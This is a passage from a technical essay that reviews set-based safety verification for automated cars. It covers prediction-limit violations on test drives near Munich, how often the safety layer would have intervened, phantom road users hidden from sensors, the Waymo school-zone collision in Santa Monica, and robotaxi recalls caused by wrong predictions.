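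It would have been surprising if a vehicle had left its predicted area, because commuters rarely brake or swerve hard enough. The acceleration limit was 10 m/s², which allowed a vehicle to be up to 20 metres from where it would be after two seconds at constant velocity. The test could have exposed a gross mistake in the program's geometry, but it provides little evidence about whether drivers stay within the lower limits that the researchers adopted later. At 5 m/s², the same distance is only 10 metres.

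Koschi and colleagues ran a similar test on 400 pedestrians and again found a coverage of 100% over two seconds, even though their acceleration limit was only 0.6 m/s². But they tested only people who were walking, and 389 of the 400 came from a recording of a street in Zurich. The limit came from the same recording, by way of an earlier paper on mobile robots, so it naturally suited most of the people tested.

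That leaves 11 pedestrians, tracked from a moving car, as independent evidence. For these pedestrians, the program added wide margins for measurement error, which made the test easier to pass.

### The route and the count

The BMW 7 series drove a 17-kilometre route four times, twice in each direction, between a BMW site in Unterschleißheim and another in Munich. Speed limits ranged from 30 km/h in town to 100 km/h on country roads. The drives took place on a Wednesday between 1:30 and 5 p.m., in the usual commuter traffic, and each took about 23 minutes.

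A human drove the car while the prediction program ran live on board. The authorities had not yet approved automated driving there, so the researchers computed the ego vehicle's plans afterwards from the recordings, and these plans did not affect anybody on the road.

Koschi and Althoff report totals of 90,779 motor vehicles, 15,650 pedestrians and 4,770 cyclists, excluding stationary objects. The pedestrians can't all be different people, since 15,650 in 92 minutes would be 170 a minute. The program made a new prediction about five times a second and presumably counted everyone in view again each time. Someone in view for ten seconds would then be counted about 54 times.

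Koschi and Althoff's percentages are therefore best read as shares of predictions. One jogger keeping pace with a slow queue could account for a hundred violations, so the percentages are much less certain than you would expect from the large totals.

### Which limits people broke

When a measurement breaks a numerical limit, the program replaces the limit with the measured value plus a small threshold. The table shows how often this happened for each kind of road user, and the average and most extreme new limits. When a rule without a number is broken, the program switches it off.

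| Limit | Default | Share of predictions that broke it | Average new limit | Most extreme new limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: acceleration or braking | 8.0 m/s² | 0.03% | 9.50 m/s² | 15.14 m/s² |
| Vehicles: speed, as a multiple of the speed limit | 1.2 | 0.21% | 1.43 | 3.36 |
| Vehicles: acceleration that engine power allows | – | 0.83% | – | – |
| Vehicles: no reversing | – | 2.01% | – | – |
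| Vehicles: staying in permitted lanes | – | 2.27% | – | – |
| Pedestrians: acceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 6.91% | 2.18 m/s² | 7.41 m/s² |
| Pedestrians: speed | 2.0 m/s | 5.83% | 3.39 m/s | 6.78 m/s |
| Cyclists: acceleration or braking | 3.5 m/s² | 0.59% | 4.57 m/s² | 7.89 m/s² |
| Cyclists: speed | 12.0 m/s | 0.27% | 12.92 m/s | 13.48 m/s |
| Cyclists: staying in permitted lanes | – | 31.07% | – | – |

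Koschi and Althoff consider their default limits reasonable because the average new limits are only slightly higher. That is fair for vehicles and cyclists, but the average new acceleration limit for pedestrians is more than twice its default, and their average new speed limit is 70% above its default.

### Rule-breaking or bad measurements?

Koschi and Althoff attribute most of the violations to imprecise measurements or gaps in the map, and the rest to people who actually broke the limits. They don't say how many belong to each group, but for some violations the cause is clear from the values.

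A few of the measurements are implausible. The highest new acceleration limit for vehicles implies a measurement of 14.6 m/s² (1.5 g), more than ordinary road tyres can deliver. The program also had to allow one vehicle to reverse at 10.9 m/s (39 km/h), probably because the tracking software confused the vehicle's front and back. A speed of 3.36 times the limit would mean about 100 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. That could have been a reckless driver, but more likely the map put a car from a main road onto a side street.

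The 31.07% for cyclists is due more to the map than to how cyclists rode. In one recorded scene, a cyclist rode beside the BMW where the map had no bicycle lane. The program then dropped the rule that cyclists stay in their lanes, along with every other limit that depends on a lane, leaving only the limit on acceleration. At 3.5 m/s², that limit allows the cyclist to be almost 16 metres off course in any direction after three seconds. The planner found no safe trajectory in this scene, partly because the map lacked that lane.

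The pedestrian figures are harder to dismiss, because the average new speed limit, 3.39 m/s, is a jogger's pace, and even the highest is within reach of a fast runner. The acceleration limit is also so low that someone who goes from standing still to an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 m/s in one second breaks it.

Some of these pedestrians may have been walking normally. The 2018 version of the method compared the top of the measured speed range with the speed limit. Speed measurements in that study were sometimes uncertain by 1.5 m/s, so a person walking at 1.4 m/s could count as moving at 2.9 m/s. If the 2020 version does the same, the count mixes runners with walkers whose speeds were measured poorly, and the published figures don't separate the two.

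Someone can briefly break a limit and still stay inside the predicted region. The person who reaches walking speed in one second gets at most 28 centimetres beyond the region predicted with a 1 m/s² limit, and the margin for measurement error may well absorb that. Koschi and Althoff counted broken limits rather than departures from the region, so the drives don't show how often road users stayed inside it.

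### Two sets of bounds for the same drives

Pek and Althoff analysed the same drives with different limits. Their paper lists one set of settings for all its experiments, which limits acceleration and braking to 5 m/s² for vehicles and 0.6 m/s² for pedestrians. It also limits vehicles to 13.9 m/s, half the highest speed limit on the route, so the program must have raised at least this setting on the faster roads.

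Because of this difference, the same plan at the same moment of a drive can be provably safe in one paper and unproven in the other. A car at 50 km/h travels 19.3 metres before it stops if it brakes at 5 m/s², but only 12.1 metres at 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle's plan ends two metres behind the 19.3-metre point, it passes the check with a limit of 5 m/s² and fails with a limit of 8 m/s².

Each proof is correct for its own limits, but "proved safe" means very little unless those limits are given. Here the tighter limits also make the method look better, because smaller predicted regions leave the ego vehicle more room and the layer intervenes less often. Yet people broke the tighter limits at least as often, because every pedestrian in the 6.91% who exceeded 1 m/s² also exceeded 0.6 m/s², as did an unknown number of others.

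### Loosening a limit after someone has broken it

When a road user breaks an assumed limit, the program relaxes that limit for that road user. If it measures a pedestrian accelerating at 2 m/s², it raises that pedestrian's limit to 2.5 m/s². The extra 0.5 m/s² is meant to keep the next measurement from exceeding the new limit. For a car that speeds, the program raises the permitted multiple of the speed limit in the same way. If a car drives into an oncoming lane, the program first allows it to use lanes in either direction. If that doesn't explain the car's position, the program drops the requirement that it stay on the road.

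Small measurement errors could trigger this constantly, so some rules have a tolerance. For example, sensor noise can make a stationary car seem to roll backwards slightly, so the program ignores backward speeds of up to 1 m/s.

All these changes enlarge the predicted region, so the new prediction is sound for a road user who keeps to the new limits. But the ego vehicle is already carrying out a plan that the layer checked against the old region. An old backup is guaranteed to stay valid only if other road users have stayed within the limits that were in force when the layer checked it.

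For a pedestrian who starts from standstill, it is easy to work out how far outside the old region this can lead. With a real acceleration of $a$ and an assumed limit of $a_{max}$, the excess after time $t$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}at^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_{max}t^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - a_{max})\,t^2$$

After two seconds this gives:

| Real acceleration | Distance covered | Outside the region for 1.0 m/s² | Outside the region for 0.6 m/s² |
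|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m | – | 0.8 m |
| 1.7 m/s² (average of the measured violations) | 3.4 m | 1.4 m | 2.2 m |
| 2.0 m/s² | 4.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.8 m |
| 3.0 m/s² | 6.0 m | 4.0 m | 4.8 m |

In the last row, the pedestrian ends up running at 6 m/s, which is a hard sprint but still below the highest speed limit the program had to set during the drives. Four metres is more than the width of a lane.

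Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h and will pass 1.8 metres to the side of a pedestrian standing 19.5 metres ahead. If the program assumes the pedestrian accelerates at no more than 1 m/s², the pedestrian could move at most 1.6 metres before the car has gone by, so the plan passes the check. The pedestrian then starts running towards the road, accelerating at 2 m/s². If the program needs 0.3 seconds to measure this and the brakes need another 0.3 seconds to act, the car has 11.2 metres left when it starts to slow down. Stopping at 8 m/s² takes 12.1 metres, so the car hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h.

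Loosening the limit was still worthwhile, because the car would otherwise have arrived at 50 km/h. Loosening works much better when people break a limit well before they become dangerous. If someone is running along the pavement 60 metres ahead, for example, the program has time to enlarge the region and the planner has time to slow the car. When a collision is inevitable, Koschi and Althoff propose switching to a mode meant to make it less severe. This is sensible, but the proof doesn't cover it.

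### How often the layer would have taken over

Pek and Althoff asked how often their safety layer would have interrupted the human driver. They treated the driver's current steering and speed as the intended trajectory and tried to find a fail-safe trajectory of up to five seconds for it. The layer would have taken over whenever they found none.

The paper reports the drive with the most interventions. In that drive, 101 of the 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed. Over 23 minutes, that averages about one second of intervention per minute. The failed checks came in runs, so there must have been well under 101 separate interventions.

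Pek and Althoff then went through the failures by hand and sorted them.

| Cause of the failed check | Number | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Justified |
| Very imprecise measurements | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly on the road | 3 | Justified |
| Map lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | Unjustified |
| Solver found no trajectory although one existed | 14 | Unjustified |
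| Vehicle left the mapped area to park | 7 | Unjustified |

By this count, 47 of the interventions were justified and 54 were not. The 47 include 18 cases of imprecise measurement, which could be classified either way. In these cases the layer was right to reject a plan it couldn't verify, but there may have been nothing dangerous on the road, and a passenger would have called the intervention a false alarm. Counting them as false alarms raises the share of unjustified interventions from 53% to 71%.

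The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and cut the car's speed by 30%. Pek and Althoff think passengers wouldn't immediately notice. But from 50 km/h, this means slowing to 35 km/h at an average of 2.4 m/s². Most passengers would surely notice that, as would a driver close behind.

Several of the causes look easy to remove. A better solver would deal with 14 failures and a larger map with seven. The biggest group, 33 failures, arose because the map didn't show who had priority, so the program predicted that oncoming cars might turn left across the BMW's path at any time. Adding right-of-way rules would stop this, but unlike the other repairs, it would add the assumption that other drivers give way when they should. Some drivers don't, and the layer would no longer allow for that.

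The 98.36% is the share of moments at which the layer had a backup that was safe under its assumptions. Pek and Althoff don't report whether anyone broke those assumptions after a successful check, so the figure doesn't show how often the backup would have worked.

### Would the car keep stopping and starting?

A common worry about planning for the worst case is that the car will hardly get anywhere. Two of the experts whose comments the Science Media Centre collected in September 2020 raised this worry, but they were discussing Pek and colleagues' paper on recorded traffic scenes, not the intervention study.

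Heydecker, the transport researcher, called the resulting control "safe to the point of conservatism". He argued that a human driver anticipates what others are about to do, while the layer allows for everything they might lawfully do, which leads to low speeds and stop-go movement. He thought it could work in plazas where vehicles and pedestrians mix at low speed, or on roads reserved for automated vehicles. McDermid, the safety engineer, read one of the paper's figures as showing a vehicle on a fail-safe path more than half the time. He thought such a car would be a nuisance to others and possibly a danger.

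A day after these comments, Althoff expressed the opposite view in a TUM press release, *The accident preventers* (2020), though he wasn't responding to them. He said simulations had established that the software causes no "loss of performance in terms of driving behavior". Those simulations used only a few recorded scenes, so they are weak support for such a broad claim. The intervention study is stronger evidence, and Pek and Althoff conclude from it that the layer does not make a vehicle overly conservative.

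McDermid's "more than half the time" and the study's 1.64% are compatible because the researchers chose the recorded scenes for their difficulty, whereas the drives were mostly ordinary driving on roads where the BMW had the right of way. A cautious planner gets stuck at unprotected left turns, and this route can't have had many of them.

The human driver also made the test easier by anticipating trouble and slowing down early, so the layer mostly checked easy situations. Heydecker's complaint was that the layer itself lacks this anticipation. A planner that anticipates less than the driver did would probably trigger more interventions.

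The interventions were also hypothetical, because the human in the recording drove on after every failed check. A real intervention would have slowed the car. Other drivers might then have moved into the gap in front of it, which could have caused the next failure, or the car might have missed a chance to turn. Stop-go driving arises from such chains of events, and a study that does not carry out the interventions cannot detect them.

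A quarter of the failed checks, however, came from the human following too closely, and an automated planner that kept its distance would avoid those. The study shows that the layer would seldom interrupt a competent driver on this route, which answers the fear that the predicted regions are too large for anything to pass the check. Heydecker's objection remains largely open, because nobody measured how long the journey would take a self-driving car under the layer's control.

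### People who don't follow the rules

The other frequent objection is to the assumption that road users obey the law. Chrisley, the cognitive scientist, argued that a system based on how people really behave could prevent collisions that this one allows. He added that it would be "cold comfort" to the family of someone killed that the automated vehicle hadn't strictly caused the crash. Sharkey, the roboticist, called the assumption mistaken. He said that other cars kept running into Google's test car when it joined motorways, because it followed the law to the letter.

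Koschi and Althoff anticipated the objection that one cannot restrict what counts as acceptable behaviour. They answer that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none, and that most probabilistic methods offer none. Pek and Althoff add that the prediction adapts to individuals who misbehave. In an interview with the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, Althoff, Pek and their colleague Stefanie Manzinger limited the promise to preventing "self-inflicted accidents" and said that perception and control need separate safeguards.

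This reply is logically right, because no guarantee can cover every possible action of every person. But the developer can choose assumptions that allow for more or less misbehaviour. The program already assumes that drivers may exceed the speed limit by up to 20%, for instance, and vehicles went beyond that in only 0.21% of the predictions made for them during the drives.

The drives suggest that Chrisley and Sharkey addressed only part of the problem. The limits that pedestrians broke most often aren't traffic rules. Jogging along a pavement and setting off briskly from a standstill are both legal, yet either can break the assumed limits. Koschi and Althoff's defence of legal assumptions therefore doesn't cover these cases.

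Chrisley also objected that the layer ignores uncertainty in the car's measurements. It does account for uncertainty by predicting from the whole measured range, which caused the 18 interventions with imprecise measurements, but it cannot treat one value in that range as more likely than another. His other objection was that the layer keeps the ego vehicle to lawful motions even when a harmless infraction would prevent a pile-up. The proof does not depend on this restriction, so a developer could open the hard shoulder to emergency manoeuvres, as Pek did on the test track.

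Allowing for more human behaviour brings back the problem that Heydecker and McDermid described. If the default limits for pedestrians were the average new limits from the drives, 2.18 m/s² and 3.39 m/s, the program would have to assume that somebody standing at the kerb could move up to 4.1 metres in two seconds, instead of 2 metres. If it also stopped assuming that people stay on the pavement, every person waiting at the roadside would block the whole nearest lane.

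## Planning for road users the sensors cannot see

The BMW's sensors could detect everyone who broke a limit on the Munich drives, but the prediction program only covers road users who have been detected. If a child is hidden behind a parked van, the program computes no region for her, and a plan to drive past the van at 50 km/h passes the check. The set $O_B(t)$ is too small because it omits her region, so the proof no longer holds.

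Automated cars have collided with road users hidden from their sensors. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three such collisions from reports that the driverless taxi company Waymo sent to the US road safety regulator. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a car in October 2023 and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in February 2024. In Phoenix, an SUV hid a left-turning car in April 2024. The collisions caused only minor injuries.

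### Phantoms at the edge of the view

Koschi and Althoff define the field of view as the area in which the sensors are certain to detect every road user. Any undetected road user must therefore be outside this area when the prediction begins, and can enter it only by crossing its edge. The program finds every place on the map where this edge cuts across a lane, cycle lane or pavement, and adds a phantom road user there, an imaginary one that represents anyone who might be present.

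Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) had already done this for hidden vehicles in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*. They represent each phantom from the start as a set of states that covers the whole width of the cut and every speed from zero to the assumed maximum. For a phantom pedestrian, the set also includes every direction the pedestrian could face. The program then predicts the phantom like a detected road user, with the same discs and lane limits. The researchers rejected placing random imaginary cars behind each obstacle, because no computationally feasible number of samples would verify a plan.

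One phantom can represent a whole queue of hidden cars, so the program doesn't need their number or positions. A car 20 metres behind the edge of the visible area reaches that edge later and can't exceed the speed cap, so it never gets ahead of a phantom that starts at the edge at that cap. The slowest version of the phantom stays at the edge, and the predicted region covers everything between the slowest and fastest versions.

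In the ego vehicle's own lane, the worst case beyond the edge of the sensors' view is something that isn't moving, so Koschi and Althoff assume a stationary phantom obstacle there. The ego vehicle must therefore always be able to stop within the distance it can see.

To save computing time, the program drops the many phantoms that can't affect the plan. Orzechowski and colleagues drop a phantom if its lane never meets the ego vehicle's route or if traffic there drives away out of view. They also ignore the lane behind the ego vehicle, since a driver approaching from behind is responsible for the gap. Where the edge of the sensors' view cuts the same lane several times, they keep only the nearest phantom, which covers the others. Keeping any of these phantoms by mistake only wastes computing time. They also drop phantoms in lanes that have to give way, which is much riskier because it relies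 on hidden drivers yielding.

Koschi and Althoff tested their version at a simulated junction in Munich, where the ego vehicle had to give way to crossing traffic. The sensors reached 33 metres, and two cars and a cyclist blocked part of the view. The program created three moving phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantoms, then predicted one second ahead in 0.1-second steps. It didn't let the oncoming phantom turn left, because the ego vehicle had priority over it. The test map had layers for vehicles and bicycles but none for pedestrians, so the program couldn't place phantom pedestrians behind the cars.

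The real drives near Munich tested even less of the method. The program predicted 211,863 phantoms over the four drives, about seven in each planning step, but it treated the field of view as a rectangle reaching 100 metres along the road and 60 metres to the side. It ignored anything inside the rectangle that would block the view, so it predicted no phantoms behind a parked van. The drives show that a car's computer can handle the extra predictions, but not how the car would drive along a street full of parked vehicles if it had to allow for phantoms behind them.

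### Three blind junctions

Orzechowski and colleagues simulated blocked views at three junctions, with hidden vehicles but no pedestrians. Their ego vehicle had a target speed of 9 m/s and a sensor with perfect perception and a range of 50 metres. Its backup was to brake at 4 m/s², half of what dry asphalt allows. Hidden vehicles could exceed the speed limit by 10%.

At a T-junction, a large container hid the eastern arm of the main road until the ego vehicle was about two metres from joining it. Without phantoms, the ego vehicle kept its speed for 2.1 seconds, saw a car coming and braked as hard as it could. Stopping from 9 m/s takes five metres, so it ended up in the other car's path. Whether they collided depended on the other driver, who might have been speeding or on a wet road. With phantoms, the ego vehicle slowed before it could see anything and stopped to give way. If the main road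 had been empty, the ego vehicle could have joined it without stopping, after slowing to about 2.4 m/s.

The ego vehicle also had to slow considerably at a crossroads where a house hid the road to the right. Orzechowski and colleagues call this appropriate and point out that the real junction has traffic lights.

In the last simulation, a passing car blocked the view as well, and the ego vehicle slowed down even more. Much of this slowing was unnecessary. The sensors had seen part of the lane just before the car blocked it, but the program did not store this information and assumed that a hidden vehicle could be anywhere behind the obstruction. Suppose the lane had been empty for 30 metres half a second earlier. At 12.1 m/s, the highest speed that the program allowed there, a hidden vehicle could have travelled only about six metres into that stretch, so the other 24 must still be empty.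 The planner by Nyberg and colleagues keeps track of this, which shrinks the phantoms without weakening the proof.

### How fast past a parked van?

Pedestrians are harder to plan for than cars because they can step out almost anywhere and very close to the vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle passes a parked van with a side gap $g$ of 1.5 metres. Someone hidden at the far end of the van walks straight out, close to the bumper, so the sensors first detect them when they are level with the van's side. At a speed $u$ of 2 m/s, the default maximum for pedestrians, the person reaches the ego vehicle's path after $g/u$ = 0.75 seconds.

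The ego vehicle's brakes act after a reaction time $\rho$ of 0.3 seconds and deliver $b$ = 8 m/s². If it has to be standing still by the time the person gets there, wherever it was when the person appeared, its speed can be at most

$$v = b\left(\frac{g}{u} - \rho\right) = 8 \cdot (0.75 - 0.3) = 3.6 \text{ m/s}$$

or 13 km/h. From that speed it stops within 1.9 metres. The result depends heavily on how fast the program lets hidden people move:

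| Pedestrian's speed | Highest speed with a 1.5 m gap | Highest speed with a 3 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s (ordinary walk) | 22 km/h | 53 km/h |
| 2 m/s (default maximum) | 13 km/h | 35 km/h |
| 3 m/s (jog) | 6 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 4 m/s | 2 km/h | 13 km/h |
| 5 m/s (run) | 0 km/h | 9 km/h |

A runner at 5 m/s crosses the 1.5-metre gap in 0.3 seconds, so no speed is safe for a vehicle whose brakes begin to act only then. Moving over to leave three metres helps more than reacting faster. It allows the same vehicle to drive at 35 km/h, whereas a vehicle that reacted instantly could drive at only 22 km/h with the 1.5-metre gap.

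These speed limits are strict because they cover a person who appears at the worst possible moment. A planner could instead let the vehicle drive on whenever its front bumper would pass the person's path before the person got there. That doubles the permitted speed to 26 km/h for the default pedestrian, but the person could then walk into the side of the moving vehicle, and the occupancies would still overlap. Human drivers fall far short of the strict standard. A driver who takes one second to react couldn't pass this van at any speed and be sure of stopping for a pedestrian moving at 2 m/s, so anyone who drives down a street of parked vans accepts some risk of hitting a person.

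A hidden person slows the ego vehicle much more than a visible one. If the sensors saw someone standing still at the corner of the van, the default limit of 1 m/s² on that person's acceleration would give the ego vehicle 1.73 seconds, enough to pass at 41 km/h. If the person is hidden in the same spot, the planner has no measured speed and must allow for them already moving at 2 m/s.

### What the phantoms take for granted

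The proof assumes that every road user is covered by a detection if inside the field of view, or by a phantom if outside it. If the program draws the field of view too large, a child in the wrongly included strip has neither, and the program plans as if she weren't there. Drawing it too small only makes the ego vehicle slower. Nyberg and colleagues, whose planner assumes perfect perception along every line of sight, therefore suggest shrinking the field of view by a small margin. This helps with errors at the boundary, but doesn't protect a person in plain sight whom the software fails to recognise.

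Detection also takes time. If the software needs 0.2 seconds of sensor data to confirm that the shape beside the van is a person, the ego vehicle in the example starts braking 0.2 seconds later, and its permitted speed drops from 13 to 7 km/h.

Assuming a maximum speed is riskier for hidden pedestrians than for visible ones. The program can raise the limit for a visible pedestrian if it measures them running, but it can't measure a hidden pedestrian's speed, so it has no way to correct the default of 2 m/s if that is too low.

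Priority rules matter most. The default rule is that pedestrians keep off the road except at crossings, so the phantom pedestrian behind the van never steps out and the ego vehicle may pass at 50 km/h. The 13 km/h in the example applies only if the developer changes the rule to allow hidden pedestrians to step into the road.

The same rule keeps traffic moving past side streets. Suppose the ego vehicle is on a main road and a building hides all but the last five metres of a side street before the two routes cross. A car leaving the side street at 50 km/h covers those five metres in 0.36 seconds. If the program assumes that hidden drivers give way, it can ignore this phantom. If it doesn't, the ego vehicle has only 0.06 seconds left after its reaction time and can't clear the junction at any ordinary speed. It has to creep forward until it can see far enough up the side street. Pulling away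 at 2 m/s², it needs 2.8 seconds to move eight metres and get its whole length across one lane. A car at 50 km/h travels 39 metres in that time, so the ego vehicle has to see at least that far.

The vehicle would have to repeat this at every blind side street, even though it has right of way. On the Munich drives, the lack of right-of-way rules in the map caused the same problem with visible cars.

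So developers have to keep most priority assumptions and decide where to drop them. Assuming that road users will give way seems reasonable for drivers in side streets, because they can usually see a give-way sign and know what it requires, but much less reasonable for children.

### Slowing down before the view closes

A planner that only checks its plans against phantoms detects late that the vehicle is going too fast. In all three of Orzechowski and colleagues' simulations, the ego vehicle used its backup manoeuvre even when no other vehicle was moving. They said a better planner would slow down sooner. Nyberg and colleagues, from Swedish universities and the truck maker Traton, published such a planner in July 2026. It combines a forecast of what will probably happen ("hope") with a fallback for the worst case ("prepare").

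The planner builds a tree of possible speed profiles in five stages, five seconds in total. At each stage it tries 128 ways to continue every surviving profile. It also works out how far the sensors would see from the new position, which a planner that checks only the present view doesn't do. A continuation survives if it meets both of these conditions:

- The ego vehicle hits nobody if visible vehicles keep their present speed and hidden ones stay hidden.
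- From the end of the stage, full braking would keep the ego vehicle clear of every place that a visible or hidden vehicle could reach.

To stop the tree from growing too large, the planner sorts the survivors into 32 speed ranges and keeps the cheapest in each. The cost at each moment is

$$c = j^2 + \lambda\,(v - v_{des})^2$$

where $j$ is the jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), $v_{des}$ is the speed the vehicle would like to drive, and $\lambda$ sets how much that speed matters. Only the hopeful forecast enters the cost. The worst case can rule a plan out but doesn't make it more expensive, so a remote danger doesn't slow the vehicle as long as it could still stop. If no plan survives, the vehicle carries out the fallback from the previous cycle, by the same induction that Pek and Althoff use.

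Nyberg and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a single lane that runs over a crest. The vehicle starts at 14 m/s, has a target speed of 15 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its view shrinks from 50 metres to 15 metres as it nears the top. In one version the road beyond is empty, and in the other a stationary car is just out of sight. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, the vehicle can stop within 15 metres only from about 11 m/s or less.

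Three versions of the planner responded differently to a stationary car hidden behind a crest. The first ignored hidden vehicles, stayed close to its target speed and couldn't stop when the car came into view. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s would still hit the car at about 10 m/s. The second version added a safety filter that checked each of this planner's plans against hidden vehicles. The filter did nothing for the first two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not anything was behind the crest. If the road was empty, the vehicle then accelerated sharply until the filter restricted it again. The third version, the new planner, slowed down earlier and more gently. The filter never intervened, and the vehicle could still stop for the stationary car.

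The filter and the new planner both prevented the collision, so the new planner's advantage is the smoother drive. Smoothness also matters for safety, because a car that brakes hard for an empty road risks being hit from behind. But the evidence comes from one vehicle in one lane, with perfect sensors and a crest whose shape was given in advance. Nyberg and colleagues plot the speeds but don't measure comfort or journey time over a longer drive. A crest is also easy to anticipate, whereas a street of parked vans has a blind spot every few metres, and the planner could do little there except drive slowly the whole way.

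### The collision in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The most detailed official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was driving empty at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one on the kerb side, went round the front of it and crossed quickly behind the large SUV ahead, into the Waymo car's path. The area around the car's front right headlight hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

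Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to below 6 mph before it hit her. The official accounts differ on some details. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the federal road safety regulator's investigation, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes a queue, as does Waymo's own filing, reproduced in *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). The NTSB also says that the girl reported minor injuries, while police told reporters that first responders had found none, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026).

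Waymo also claims that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both brake at 8 m/s², the human brakes a quarter of a second later than Waymo's car, which is plausible. But the comparison starts with both already beside the queue at 17 mph, so it doesn't test whether a careful driver would have been going that fast there. According to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), the model behind the claim couldn't reproduce what a human does in the run-up to a crash. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, developed with TU Delft, that can reproduce this behavior.

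If the car had been travelling at 15 mph, with the same braking and the same first sight of the girl, it would have stopped short of her. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and 17² − 6² is 253, or about 15.9², so the distance the car used to slow from 17 to 6 mph would have been enough to stop it from 15.9 mph. The speed limit was 25 mph where the car hit her, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

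A planner with phantoms would have slowed down only if its developers had changed several default assumptions. They would have had to make it treat each gap in the queue as a place where a pedestrian could emerge. Koschi and Althoff let users add such places, such as doors, to the map, but gaps between queuing cars move, so the software would have to find them as it drove. The developers would also have had to let phantom pedestrians cross in the middle of the block, because under the default priority rule the planner could have driven past the queue at 25 mph and still counted as legally safe.

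It would also have needed a realistic speed for the girl. The NTSB says only that she crossed at a rapid pace, and there is no record of the gap between the car and the Suburban. If the gap was 1.5 metres, the car's speed limit from the table above is 13 km/h (8 mph) for a pedestrian moving at 2 m/s and 6 km/h (4 mph) for one moving at 3 m/s. At 17 mph, the car would have been guaranteed to stop only for people moving at up to 1.2 m/s, which is slower than an ordinary walk. The 8 and 4 mph limits are well below the 15 mph that would have been enough on the day, because the girl didn't appear at the worst moment. She came from the car's left and had crossed almost its whole width when its right side hit her.

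NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. It asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones and children, but the public copy of Waymo's reply leaves out the answers. The NTSB hadn't determined a probable cause in its March report, and both investigations were still open in June.

A planner could exercise appropriate caution by suspending the priority rule near schools at the start and end of the school day, which needs only a map and a clock. The delay would be small. Passing a queue of five vehicles, perhaps 30 metres long, takes about four seconds longer at 13 km/h than at 27 km/h. Allowing for a child moving at 3 m/s would add about 15 seconds. Using the same settings on every street with parked cars, however, would limit the car to between 6 and 13 km/h wherever it had no room to move over.

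## Crashes in which the prediction of another road user was wrong

The girl in Santa Monica came out from between two vehicles, so no program could predict her movement until the car's sensors detected her. In the crashes below, the sensors detected the other road user in good time, but the software predicted the wrong movement. Nobody has reported that any of these cars used set-based prediction, so the crashes aren't failures of that method. But the official records describe the mistakes in enough detail to check whether a worst-case set would have contained the road user's actual movement.

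The predicted set of positions that another road user could reach covers even unlikely movements, as long as the prediction's assumptions permit them. But the set can be wrong if the program is given the wrong speed, shape or class (car, cyclist or pedestrian), because it then computes the region for a road user with those properties instead of the real one.

### A car that stopped instead of pulling out

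On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, hit a passenger car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. The other car had been creeping out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane. According to Claims Journal (2025), the robotaxi slowed and steered right because its software predicted that the car would keep going, but the car stopped to let it pass. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" about the other car, which left the robotaxi unable to respond in time.

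Zoox stopped all its driverless cars after the crash. Two days later, simulations showed that the problem arose only above 40 mph, so the company resumed driving in areas with lower speeds. By 17 April it had updated the software in all 270 vehicles. The filing doesn't explain what the update changed.

A worst-case set would have handled this easily. It includes both the possibility that a car creeping out of a driveway stops and the possibility that it accelerates, so any plan that needed the car to move out of the way would have failed the check. From 40 mph, the robotaxi could have stopped within about 25 metres if its brakes acted after 0.3 seconds and slowed it at 8 m/s².

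Few other recalls in 2025 and 2026 were attributed to a wrong prediction. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns heavy smoke that the software might not detect. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 because of problems involving closed motorway lanes and police hand signals. Rivian's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V585* (2026) covers 24,214 cars whose driver-assistance software "may incorrectly identify other vehicles", but the report doesn't say how.

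It is less clear whether wrong predictions contributed to crashes involving the robotaxi company Avride. NHTSA opened an investigation after 16 reports of crashes, including some in which Avride's cars changed lanes into other vehicles. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) gives the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". A car that moves into an occupied lane may well have predicted that the other vehicle would be somewhere else. Companies describe the causes of their recalls themselves, so a count of recalls by stated cause probably misses some that involved wrong predictions.

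### A bus whose front section was out of sight

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a joint. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives the order of events but no speeds or times. The bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, and the software detected both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed. The software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward with the traffic and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late. Claims Journal (2023) reports moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

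A software release on 12 January had introduced the fault. Cruise updated all 300 of its systems two days after the crash and said the problem wouldn't recur, again without saying what it had changed.

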